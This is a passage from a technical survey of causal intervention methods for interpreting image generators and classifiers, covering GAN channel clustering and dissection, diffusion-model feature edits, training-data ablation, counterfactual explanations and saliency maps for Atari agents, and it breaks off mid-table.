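where the expectation runs over independent draws of z₁ and z₂. The minus signs have to go because a swap that darkens one face may lighten another, and the two would cancel. Averaging over the three colours gives a single grey map that is brightest where the group has most effect. Since all the inserted activations come from the same run, they are values that the group can take together.

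To find the groups, Besserve and colleagues made an influence map for each channel separately. They smoothed each map, set its brightest quarter of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0, and stacked the maps into a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller matrices, neither containing negative numbers, such that

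S ≈ WH

Each of the K rows of H is a template, such as a patch covering the hair. W gives the weight of each template in each channel's map, and each channel is grouped under the template with the largest weight. Templates can add to one another but never cancel, so each tends to cover a distinct part of the image.

The researchers chose K, the layer, the smoothing and the one-quarter cut-off by hand, and named the groups after looking at them. An influence map records where a channel acts but not what it does there, so channels for skin tone and for the shape of the mouth could end up in the same group. The method also depends on pictures with a regular layout. If faces could appear anywhere in the frame, averaging would blur the maps.

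### A model in which the grouping is correct

Besserve and colleagues proved that the factorisation finds the right groups in a toy generator with one hidden layer. Each of its K latent variables zₖ feeds its own group of neurons, and the picture is a weighted sum of all their activations:

Vₖ = S(Hₖzₖ),  Y = W¹V₁ + … + WᴷVₖ

Here S is an increasing function (not the matrix above), the last term belongs to the Kth group, and Hₖ and Wᵏ hold random weights. The proof also assumes that:

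- the latent variables are independent and uniformly distributed;
- there are more pixels than neurons;
- all the neurons in a group affect the same set of pixels;
- each group affects at least one pixel that no other group affects.

With probability 1, every group is then modular and the matrix of zeros and ones has only one factorisation, apart from trivial changes. That factorisation identifies the groups. This is possible because some pixels belong to only one group. In pictures of an object against a background, for example, the border might always belong to the background and the centre to the object.

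The toy generator has separate groups by design, each with its own latent variable. The theorem supports the choice of clustering method for generators that have modules, but it gives no reason to expect a trained generator to have them.

### Exchanging hair and faces

The first experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In a VAE, three clusters gave templates that matched the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face cluster gave a person someone else's features but kept the person's own hair, with no visible seam.

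To check the number of clusters, Besserve and colleagues split the channels' maps randomly into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two parts, with one part shared between the runs. With three clusters, the two runs gave the same label to more than 90 per cent of the shared maps. Agreement fell considerably with four clusters, and k-means, a more common clustering method, did worse. This is good evidence that the clusters are reproducible, but it does not establish that they are modular, since channels could fall into stable clusters by location and still depend heavily on one another.

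The results were less tidy for DCGAN, an early GAN of similar design. Three clusters were again the most stable, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so seamless hybrids are possible even when the clusters do not match the parts that people would name.

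BEGAN, a larger GAN, makes sharper faces. Changing a single layer had little visible effect, so the researchers swapped channels from the same cluster in both the fifth and sixth layers. One cluster transferred hair. A second transferred the outline of the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and a third transferred the eyelids and the shape of the face.

The researchers measured BEGAN's picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures after an image classifier has processed them. A smaller distance means more similar sets. They used 10,000 pictures of each kind and divided every distance by the one between real photographs and BEGAN's unaltered pictures:

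| Pictures | Distance from real photographs | Distance from unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, first cluster | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, second cluster | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Hybrids, third cluster | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids were thus 2 to 16 per cent further from real photographs than BEGAN's ordinary output. This is indirect evidence of faithfulness, because FID compares whole sets of images and can miss a small number of impossible faces. A direct test would search for latent variables that reproduce individual hybrids.

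### Koalas, teddy bears and backgrounds

BigGAN generates pictures in the thousand categories of ImageNet and takes the category as part of its input. Besserve and colleagues exchanged channels between runs for different categories, again in two successive layers. In hybrids of a cock and an ostrich, the bird stayed similar but the background changed. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear were stranger: one was a teddy bear in a tree, and another had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour against an indoor wooden background. In a later talk, *A causal perspective on reliable and interpretable representation learning*, Besserve (2024) reported that exchanges in several early layers separate the object from its background, while exchanges in other layers separate shape from texture.

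Pictures like these can test whether a classifier recognises an object or relies on its usual surroundings. The researchers gave koala and teddy bear hybrids to four classifiers and measured how often each recognised one of the two original categories. The classifiers tended to do so more often when the swap was near the output, where it changes few pixels. They differed most clearly on swaps in the fifth and sixth of BigGAN's 12 blocks, where Inception-ResNet did best.

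They also picked three hybrids at random and described them as roughly teddy bears in a koala's setting. The classifiers gave these answers:

| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Koala | Koala | Koala |
| Inception | Koala | Koala | Teddy |
| NASNet | Koala | Teddy | Teddy |
| Inception-ResNet | Koala | Teddy | Koala |

Besserve and colleagues concluded that NASNet copes better with a change of background. Three pictures are too few to support this, and the larger test favoured a different classifier. A swap may also have transferred some of the koala itself, which makes the correct answer uncertain. ResNet was least uncertain about hybrids from the fourth block, which rendered the object's texture well, so it may have been responding to fur rather than trees. A fair test of backgrounds would need people to confirm which object each hybrid shows.

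### Finding the units that draw a named object

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead started with a list of objects and looked for the channels, which they call units, that draw each one. They studied GANs that generate scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. A separate network labelled every pixel of each generated picture as tree, door, chair and so on.

The first step measures how closely the areas where a unit is active match the areas where an object appears. Bau and colleagues enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the places where activation exceeded a threshold. They then divided the overlap between the marked area and the object by the total area the two covered. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours and shapes. Units that matched whole objects appeared mainly in the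 middle layers, while later layers had units for materials, edges and colours.

A match of this kind is only an association, so the second step intervenes. The researchers turned a set of units U off by setting it to zero, or on by setting it to a constant typical of the object. The average causal effect on object c is

δ = E[amount of c with U on] − E[amount of c with U off]

There are too many sets of 20 units out of 512 to try them all, so they gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, adjusted all the numbers together to raise δ, and added a penalty that favoured small sets.

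In the conference-room generator, removing 20 units deleted most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were removed. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. It may also have redundant units for them. They had found 31 units that matched tables or their parts in the dining-room generator and 65 that matched sofas in a living-room generator. If the conference-room generator has as many for chairs, removing 20 would leave others in place. Removing larger sets would help decide between these explanations.

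The effect of turning units on depended on the surroundings. Setting the same 20 door units to the same value added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, but added nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must therefore suppress a door in the wrong place. An influence map would not show this dependence because it averages over all pictures.

Bau and colleagues also spent about ten minutes picking out the 20 units that were most active in pictures with obvious flaws. Removing them lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. These figures come from pictures in which the faulty units were highly active, so the gain across all the generator's pictures would be smaller.

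Labels make the effects easy to interpret, but limit the search to objects that the labelling network can label. For example, one unit consistently responded to white bars above and below a picture, which the network had no label for. Besserve and colleagues don't need labels, but have to interpret the groups afterwards.

### Redesigning one stage of a generator

A hybrid can only recombine activations that the generator already produces. Besserve, Sun and colleagues asked in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (2021) when changing a generator's equations would give sensible pictures of things missing from the training data. In their first example, they found the channels in a face generator's last hidden layer that control hair, and changed the weights that turn those channels into colours instead of swapping activations. The faces kept the same haircuts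 but had fluorescent hair, which is very rare in CelebA.

The theory models a generator as two stages, X = f₂(f₁(Z)), and assumes that the real process behind the data has the same form. Under the idea of independent mechanisms, each stage of a real process can change without affecting the others. In a toy example, f₁ places two dots side by side and f₂ draws an eye at each dot. Stretching the output of f₁ moves the eyes apart without widening either eye, and real faces can differ in the same way.

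A generator can fit the training data perfectly and still fail this test. For any reversible function ω, the stages ω⁻¹∘f₁ and f₂∘ω together produce the same pictures as f₁ and f₂, because ω in the second stage undoes ω⁻¹ in the first. If the trained stages differ from the real ones in this way, stretching the first stage may fill the picture with stripes instead of moving the eyes.

Besserve and colleagues therefore settle for less than recovering the true stages. They choose a group G of reversible changes, such as all horizontal stretches, and call a trained generator G-equivalent to the true process if both give the same range of results when every change in G acts on the first stage. Since nobody can compare a generator with an unknown process, they check a weaker property called genericity. The analyst picks a measurable feature of the pictures and checks that its value matches its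 average over all the changes in G. For stretching, the feature is the pictures' total power, meaning the summed strength of their coarse and fine patterns. The check then reduces to a spectral density ratio:

ρ = ⟨|k̂₁|²|k̂₂|²⟩ / (⟨|k̂₁|²⟩⟨|k̂₂|²⟩)

The angle brackets denote an average over frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and |k̂₁|² and |k̂₂|² are the strengths of the two stages at each frequency. The ratio is 1 if these strengths are unrelated.

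Ordinary training can push ρ away from 1. Suppose the only requirement at each frequency is that two positive weights a and b have the right product. Training by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts weights using random samples of data, first finds some pair with that product and then drifts towards the pair with a = b. With four frequencies, the drift looks like this:

| | a² | b² | ab | ρ |
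|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stages | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| After the drift | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1.23 |

The products are the same, so the pictures are too. But the two stages have become copies of each other, and changing one no longer corresponds to changing one part of the real process. The proposed remedy alternates ordinary training steps with steps that bring ρ back towards 1.

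Besserve and colleagues tried this on a VAE that generates faces, stretching all the activations in one layer by half. In a middle layer, the stretch moved the eyes apart but roughly kept their size. In a later layer with fewer channels, it caused stripes, which grew worse after 40,000 more training steps, as the theory predicts. The remedy limited this deterioration. To measure errors, they compared these pictures with the original output stretched as a whole. This comparison is imperfect because even an ideal result would differ from the stretched output, since it would keep the eyes at their original width, so the growth in error during training is more informative than its size.

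### Interventions inside diffusion models

Most of the more recent work concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. The starting noise is exogenous, so the analyst reuses it for every counterfactual.

Many of these studies use sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. *One-Step is Enough* trained them on the fast model SDXL Turbo and found that the features also worked in the slower SDXL model without further training. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) extended the method to the much larger FLUX.

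In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested whether the same kind of intervention has different effects at different times during image generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they strengthened the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. Separately, they added a style feature, such as a cartoon look, across the whole picture.

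| Stage | Object features in one quarter | Style feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object appears there | The layout changes but the style does not |
| Middle | The layout stays and local distortions appear | The style changes and the layout stays |
| Final | Small details change | Small textures change |

The layout results fit a separate finding by Tinaz and colleagues, who used activations from the first step to predict roughly where objects would appear. The style results are less certain, because the researchers chose the style features at the middle stage and used the nearest matches in word meaning at the other two. A poor match could also explain why the style failed to appear at those stages.

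Early interventions had to be strong to work. Tinaz and colleagues suspected that information was reaching the output through skip connections, which carry activations past the altered layer. BEGAN and BigGAN have skip connections too, which may be one reason a swap in a single layer had so little effect on them.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single features on 1,000 editing tasks, such as making a dress red. They kept the prompt, the noise and the sampling settings fixed and added one feature's direction to the activations within the outline of the object. Their reference was the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt describing the desired picture. The best single features achieved 78 to 86 per cent of the reference's gain, depending on the model. These are best cases, because for each picture Xu and colleagues chose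 the strength of the added direction that gave the highest score.

Edits that better matched the request did not reliably cause less change outside the outline. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patterns that activate a feature are separate from the effects of adding it. Location also matters in *ActErase* (2026), which removes an unwanted concept by replacing activations with harmless ones. Replacing them everywhere was too imprecise, so the method first marks the regions where the concept is active.

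The closest recent counterpart to the hybrids is in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* by Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026). They trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at an intermediate step. For each of five attributes, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in that attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They used gradients to estimate how far swapping each of 1,375 components would move the language model's answer from one value to the other.

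They checked the estimates by swapping the highest-scoring components at every step. An AI judge decided whether the attribute had changed:

| Components swapped | Chosen with the language model | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

A few components therefore have a large effect on these attributes. The success rate measures only whether the attribute changed, not whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, as it should if the components form a module. Some of the top components, in the earliest blocks, were important for every attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues studied a single model and did not check the AI judge's judgments against people's.

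### Removing the influence of one training source

Parts of a generator can also correspond to parts of its training data. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) asked what a diffusion model would have produced if one artist or photograph had been missing from its training data. The obvious method is to retrain the model without each source in turn, which requires 8,000 more models for 8,000 sources.

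Dai and Gifford instead train a small set of diffusion models and average their predictions at every step. Each source has a code of zeros and ones that determines which models train on it, and all the codes contain the same number of ones. With four models and two ones per code, there is room for six sources:

| Source | Code | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 |
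| C | 1001 | 1, 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3, 4 |

To remove source A, the analyst drops models 1 and 2 and generates the picture again from the same noise. Neither remaining model was trained on A, but each of the other sources was used to train at least one of them. The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of models, so 22 models, each trained on half the sources, could cover 705,432 sources.

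Removing one source this way also removes half the models, so the picture may change for reasons unrelated to that source. Two sources with nearly identical codes will also appear to have similar effects, whatever they contain. Dai and Gifford compared their method with retraining on a set of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they checked whether any of the eight most influential training images was also among the eight that looked most similar. This happened 272 times with their method and 283 times with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods agree with visual similarity about equally often, but they may not pick the same images.

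With small training sets, the most influential images usually resembled the generated picture, but this resemblance faded with larger sets. In a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a training image that closely matched the output often made no visible difference. The largest change that removing any single source could cause also shrank steadily as the training set grew. This finding is stronger because the pictures barely changed even with half the models gone.

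Dai and Gifford call a picture unattributable if removing any one source leaves it exactly the same. They found 14 among 3,731 black-and-white digits, using 20 models and 190 sources. Each model was trained on about a tenth of the data, so removing a source meant dropping the two or so models trained on it. They suggest that such pictures might escape copyright rules that depend on access to the original work. But they removed only one source at a time. If a model learned the same style from two artists, removing one artist's work would leave the other's. An unattributable picture may therefore depend on several sources jointly, and finding those sources would require removing them in groups.

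## Explaining an image classifier through a generator's latent variables

A generator can also help explain a separate network, such as an image classifier. An analyst can generate versions of a picture that differ in one property and compare the classifier's outputs. In the previous section, researchers changed equations inside a generator. Here the analyst leaves the classifier intact and usually changes a latent variable or another cause of the picture. In the functional causal model, the latent variables determine the picture, and the picture determines the classifier's output. This method can show that an output depends on the loops of a handwritten 8, but not which filters detect them.

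### Separating what matters to the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a generator for each classifier they wanted to explain. Its latent variables form two groups. The K variables in α should influence the classifier's output Y, while the L variables in β supply whatever else the generator needs to draw realistic pictures. Training adjusts the generator g to maximise

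I(α; Y) + λ · D(g(α, β), X)

The first term measures the influence of α on the output. D measures how closely the generated pictures match the distribution of real pictures X, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Nobody labels the properties in advance. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but training uses its probabilities and their gradients.

The researchers measure influence by information flow, which is the average of

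log [ p(Y | do(α)) / p*(Y) ]

where p(Y | do(α)) is the distribution of outputs after an intervention sets α, and p*(Y) is the average of those distributions over all values of α. Mutual information, I(α; Y), has the same formula with the ordinary conditional probability p(Y | α) in place of p(Y | do(α)). It normally measures only association. If a classifier responds to grass and most cows stand on grass, its output has positive mutual information with the animal, even if swapping the animal alone would change nothing.

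In the model that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use, the latent variables are independent of one another and nothing causes α. Selecting pictures in which α happens to be 1 therefore gives the same distribution of outputs as setting α to 1. As a result, information flow reduces to mutual information, which is easier to estimate.

Mutual information is also the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing α. Suppose a classifier outputs "3" and "8" equally often, so the uncertainty about its output is one bit. If a high α always gives "8" and a low α always gives "3", the information flow is one bit. The flow is zero if the two outputs remain equally likely at every value of α.

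I(α; Y) can be zero even when α affects the output, because the measure averages over β. Suppose α and β are each 1 or −1, and the output is "8" when their product is positive. Changing α would then change the output for every picture, but I(α; Y) is zero because each value of α gives "8" half the time. A version that holds β fixed, I(α; Y | β), is one bit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analyse this version, but use I(α; Y) in their main experiments.

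The researchers chose the number of variables by adding β variables until the pictures stopped improving, then turning them into α variables one at a time until the α variables' influence on the classifier's output stopped rising. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6 per cent accuracy, this gave one α variable and seven β variables. Changing α turned 3s into 8s and changed the output, while changing the β variables altered features such as stroke thickness and slant without changing the output. A heat map cannot separate these properties when they involve the same pixels.

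In a second experiment, a classifier sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, and the generator had two α and four β variables. The researchers replaced one latent variable at a time with a random value. The classifier's accuracy fell substantially when they replaced an α variable and hardly at all when they replaced a β variable.

The digit experiment is a fairly easy test. Any classifier that is nearly always right must change its output when a 3 becomes an 8, so the same α would suit almost any good classifier. The explanation also depends on λ, even when the classifier stays the same. For a simple classifier that outputs "yes" only when two coordinates are both positive, a small λ makes two α variables point in the same diagonal direction, while a larger λ pushes them towards right angles.

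### Making a counterfactual of one picture

Independent latent variables are convenient, but real properties often cause one another. The models of Pawlowski and colleagues include such links and use neural networks for the equations. Their test case was Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. They generated the data from these equations:

- t = 0.5 + u₁
- b = 64 + 191 · σ(0.5u₂ + 2t − 5)
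- x = the digit u₃, drawn with thickness t and brightness b

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are noise, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 159.5, the counterfactual "What if the strokes had been 3 thick?" takes the usual three steps:

1. Infer the noise. A brightness of 159.5 requires 0.5u₂ + 4 − 5 = 0, so u₂ is 2. This digit is unusually bright for its thickness.
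2. Replace the equation for thickness with t = 3.
3. Recompute the rest. Brightness becomes 64 + 191 · σ(2), or about 232, and the same digit is redrawn with both new values.

With the typical noise u₂ = 0, the brightness would have been only about 204.

Nobody knows the causal equations for real pictures, so networks have to learn them. Pawlowski and colleagues used reversible networks for thickness and brightness and a variational autoencoder (VAE) for the picture. Running the reversible networks backwards recovers the noise exactly. The new picture is the original plus the difference between the VAE's outputs for the new and old causes, which preserves fine detail.

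Because they knew the true equations, they could also calculate the true counterfactuals. They increased thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel for three models:

| Model | What changes in the picture | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No links between the variables | Nothing | 41.6 |
| Thickness and brightness each affect the picture | Thickness | 31.8 |
| Thickness also affects brightness | Thickness and brightness | 17.6 |

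Their brain scans can't be checked this way because nobody can observe the same brain at the same moment with a different age. Pawlowski and colleagues add that flexible models may not determine a unique counterfactual, so two models could fit the data equally well and still produce different counterfactuals.

To explain a classifier, the analyst runs it on the original picture and the counterfactual one. Any difference in its output is the total effect of changing the thickness, including the part that comes from the resulting change in brightness.

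### Two ways to make a digit brighter

An intervention on brightness replaces its equation and leaves thickness alone. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, instead keep every equation and change the noise. Theirs is a backtracking counterfactual, like the inference that someone must have turned down the knob of the gas grill. Among all the noise values u′ that would produce the required brightness, the method looks for those closest to the original values u, by minimising

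Σ wᵢ(uᵢ′ − uᵢ)²

where the weights wᵢ are normally all 1.

For the digit above, a brightness of 232 requires 0.5u₂ + 2t − 5 to rise from 0 to 2. If we measure distance in the noise of the original equations, the smallest change raises u₁ by 0.94 and u₂ by 0.24, which also makes the strokes thicker. Now take an imaginary classifier that outputs "bold" when thickness exceeds 2.5 and ignores brightness:

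| Picture | Thickness | Brightness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 159.5 | not bold |
| Intervention on brightness | 2 | 232 | not bold |
| Backtracking from brightness | 2.94 | 232 | bold |

The intervention correctly shows that brightness has no effect on this classifier. Backtracking instead considers what else would probably have been different if the digit had become this bright without any break in the causal laws. The digit would probably have been thicker, and the classifier would then have output "bold". The last row is therefore not evidence that the classifier responds to brightness.

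Kladny and colleagues found the same contrast in their generated digits. Interventions produced bright but thin strokes, which are rare in the original data. They consider this a weakness for learning how the data arose. It is partly useful for studying a classifier, because separating two linked properties requires unusual combinations of them. However, the classifier may behave differently on such images than on ordinary ones.

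The two methods agree on questions about thickness. Nothing else in the model causes thickness, so only its own noise can change. When Kladny and colleagues trained a model in which brightness caused thickness, rather than the reverse, the answers changed and began to depend on how they measured distance.

Wachter and colleagues' search for the closest input that changes a decision can be seen as a special case of backtracking in which the model contains only the picture, its noise and the classifier's output. The search keeps the classifier's equation and finds the smallest change in the noise that gives a different output. The result explains the classifier's prediction, whereas Kladny and colleagues mainly want to explain the real variables, which may have quite different causes.

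### Recombining shape, texture and background

Unusual combinations can also be used to train classifiers. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator with separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape network outputs a mask m, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. A fixed rule then combines the mask with the texture f and the background b at every pixel:

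x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

For ImageNet, all three networks began as copies of BigGAN. During training they received the same category and noise, and their combined image had to match BigGAN's. Extra penalties kept the mask close to 0 or 1, matched the texture to patches of the object and removed the object from the background. After training, each network can receive a different category, which allows a billion combinations, such as a mushroom with the texture of a barrel against a grey whale's usual background.

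Sauer and Geiger first tested whether such pictures would stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In three sets of handwritten digits, colour or texture almost always matched the digit during training but was random in the test. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Digits | Original pictures only | With ordinary generated pictures | With counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 35.9% | 40.7% | 95.1% |
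| Coloured digits and backgrounds | 10.3% | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| Textured digits and backgrounds | 10.1% | 10.4% | 85.7% |

The middle column shows that extra pictures alone did not help much. The first column shows that the original classifiers in the last two rows had learned almost nothing usable about shape. They classified every training picture correctly but did no better than guessing once colour or texture was random.

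The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Sauer and Geiger trained a classifier with three outputs, each meant to respond to only one of shape, texture and background. On pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another, an ordinary classifier's decision followed the shape 21 per cent of the time. The figure was 55 per cent for the shape output and 17 per cent for the texture output. Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1 to 74.0 per cent.

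They also measured the classifier's reliance on backgrounds by comparing its accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from their own category with its accuracy on objects shown against random backgrounds. The gap shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the classifier relied less on backgrounds. However, accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9 to 80.1 per cent. The other 2.8 points came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds, where the classifier had lost a useful clue.

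The method assumes one main object against a background, and Sauer and Geiger note that this assumption does not suit most medical images. The separation is also imperfect, since some backgrounds kept a trace of the object, such as a dog's snout, and the texture for a small bird could include large areas of sky.

### Changing one property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, tested their method on classifiers with known shortcuts. Instead of training a generator for each classifier, they used an existing image editor that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". The editor is a diffusion model, and at each step it predicts the noise to remove as

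e(z) + s[e(z, c) − e(z)]

where z is the partly finished picture, e(z) is the prediction without the instruction, and e(z, c) is the prediction with it. Raising s strengthens the edit. Penzel and Denzler increased s in small steps from 1 to 15 and recorded the classifier's output F for each picture. Their score is the average size of the slope:

E[|∇F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇F(xₖ)|

where x₁ to xₙ are the edited pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

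Measuring every step can reveal effects that a comparison of the first and last pictures would miss. If someone's hair changes from brown to grey to white, the probability that an age classifier assigns to "old" might go from 0.1 to 0.5 and back to 0.1, because some young people dye their hair white. The first and last probabilities are the same, but the average absolute change per step is 0.4.

Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the real score with the shuffled ones at a significance level of 0.01. A steady trend usually has a lower score than its shuffled versions, because shuffling creates large jumps. A significant result therefore shows that the outputs follow the order of the edits, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

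Three classifiers were trained to distinguish cats from dogs, one on images of animals of all colours and the other two on data in which fur colour predicted the animal.

| Training data | Fur score for one light-furred dog | Did the prediction change? | Average fur score for dark-furred cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.0047 |
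| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.0031 |

For the single dog, the scores hardly distinguish the biased classifiers from the unbiased one, and the change in prediction is much more informative. The difference in scores is clear across many cats. Darkening the dog's background produced scores of 0.0006 or less and changed no predictions, but all three effects were statistically significant.

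The researchers also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. Its predictions were right 82 to 84 per cent of the time for the two biased classifiers, compared with at most 68 per cent for six methods that produce heat maps. The comparison favours the score because it is calculated directly from the classifier's outputs on the edited pictures, while the other predictions had to come from how much the heat maps changed.

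A more realistic test used images of skin lesions. In some medical image collections, coloured patches appear beside harmless moles but not melanomas. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of classifier with and without this bias, then gradually blended patches into pictures of melanomas. The scores were 0.0021 to 0.0053 for the biased classifiers and at most 0.0006 for the unbiased ones. On average, the patches made a biased ResNet-18 classify melanomas as harmless.

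They also followed eight types of network while training them to classify whether a person was young. For one test picture, the effect of grey hair rose and fell repeatedly, even late in training and even when the network classified the original picture correctly after every pass through the data. An explanation of one version of a network may therefore not hold for the next.

### Is it the classifier or the generator?

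A badly edited picture is still a valid input, and the classifier's output for it is exact, but the description of the edit may be wrong. For example, if an instruction to darken the fur also changes the ears, the output shows how the classifier responds to the edited picture, but not how it responds to fur colour alone.

The supplement to the paper's 2025 version shows that the image editor can fail badly. When Penzel and Denzler used it to change backgrounds, it left one almost untouched and changed the animal instead. In another picture, it changed the background correctly but also replaced the animal. The significance test cannot detect such errors, because a gradual change to the wrong property can also produce a steady trend.

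*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro et al., 2023) proposed three measures that do not require the true counterfactual. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou et al., 2024) kept two of these and added realism and minimality. It left out the third, reversibility, because some changes cannot be undone.

| Criterion | Test | What a failure could mean for an explanation |
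|---|---|---|
| Composition | Regenerate the picture without changing anything and compare it with the original | The classifier may be responding to blur or lost detail |
| Effectiveness | Use a separate network to check whether the property has its intended value | The classifier may seem to ignore a property that never changed |
| Reversibility | Make the change, undo it and compare the result with the original | The edit may have lost other information |
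| Realism | Compare the statistics of edited and real pictures, for example by FID | The classifier may be responding to an unnatural picture |
| Minimality | Check that the picture has changed enough but no more than necessary | Another property may have caused the effect |

When explaining a classifier, composition matters most when it is measured by the change in the classifier's own output. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a photograph, 0.7 after regeneration without any change and 0.6 after darkening the fur, then regeneration accounts for 0.2 of the total drop and the fur for only 0.1. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included this kind of control by separately reporting the clothing classifier's accuracy on regenerated pictures. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) considers composition ill-defined for editors that, like Penzel and Denzler's, strengthen an instruction, and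 uses effectiveness and reversibility instead.

No single criterion is enough to evaluate counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returned the original image would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. It would score poorly on effectiveness, but effectiveness is measured with another network, which may have shortcuts of its own. If thick digits are nearly always bright in the training data, a network meant to measure brightness may partly measure thickness.

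A causal model can score perfectly on the first three criteria and still be wrong. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems by which these three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model, which includes wrong ones. For example, the Morpho-MNIST model without an arrow from thickness to brightness could reproduce each digit, change its thickness exactly and change it back, but its counterfactuals would still have the wrong brightness.

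Comparing classifiers on the same edited pictures gives more direct evidence. All three classifiers received identical pictures, so when the biased ones changed their predictions about the dog and the unbiased one did not, the difference had to come from the classifiers. The biased classifiers were probably responding to fur colour, given the known bias in the training data, but this comparison does not establish that.

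An analyst can sometimes avoid the generator. Penzel and Denzler blended real patches into the skin pictures, and they photographed toy animals on a turntable to test CLIP. CLIP matched the pictures with the correct name most strongly when they showed the animal from the side, and least strongly when they showed it from the front or back. For the cats and dogs, they replaced the failed background edits with a simple filter that brightened or darkened pixels near the edge of the picture. The unbiased classifier still mistook some of the altered dogs for cats, probably because the filter had also affected the animals. They concluded that people still need to inspect the edited pictures.

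## Explaining Atari agents by changing what they see

To find out what a trained agent responds to, an analyst can change what it sees and leave its network unchanged. Games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, are a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents. A typical agent receives the last four screens, which together show how objects are moving, and its policy chooses a joystick action such as "left" or "fire". The rewards in training are usually points. The game program stores its current state as a set of numbers, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, and draws every screen from them. If the analyst changes one of those numbers, the program draws the new screen correctly, so no image editor is needed.

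### From game state to action

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe an agent at play with a causal graph:

game state → pixels → network → action

The game's drawing function turns the state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into a score for each action. The chosen action then affects the next game state, and the process repeats many times a second.

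They used this graph to examine saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of a picture most affect a network's output. To make one, an analyst alters a small part of the screen, records how much the output changes and colours that part to show the size of the change. Jacobian maps measure the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation maps blur one region at a time, and object maps paint over a whole object with the background colour.

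All three methods change the pixels but not the game state. The drawing function could never produce a blurred ball, so the network's response to one may mean little. If the analyst instead changes the ball's position in the game state, the drawing function produces an ordinary screen for the network.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes by what they change:

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
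|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene in a line of symmetry |
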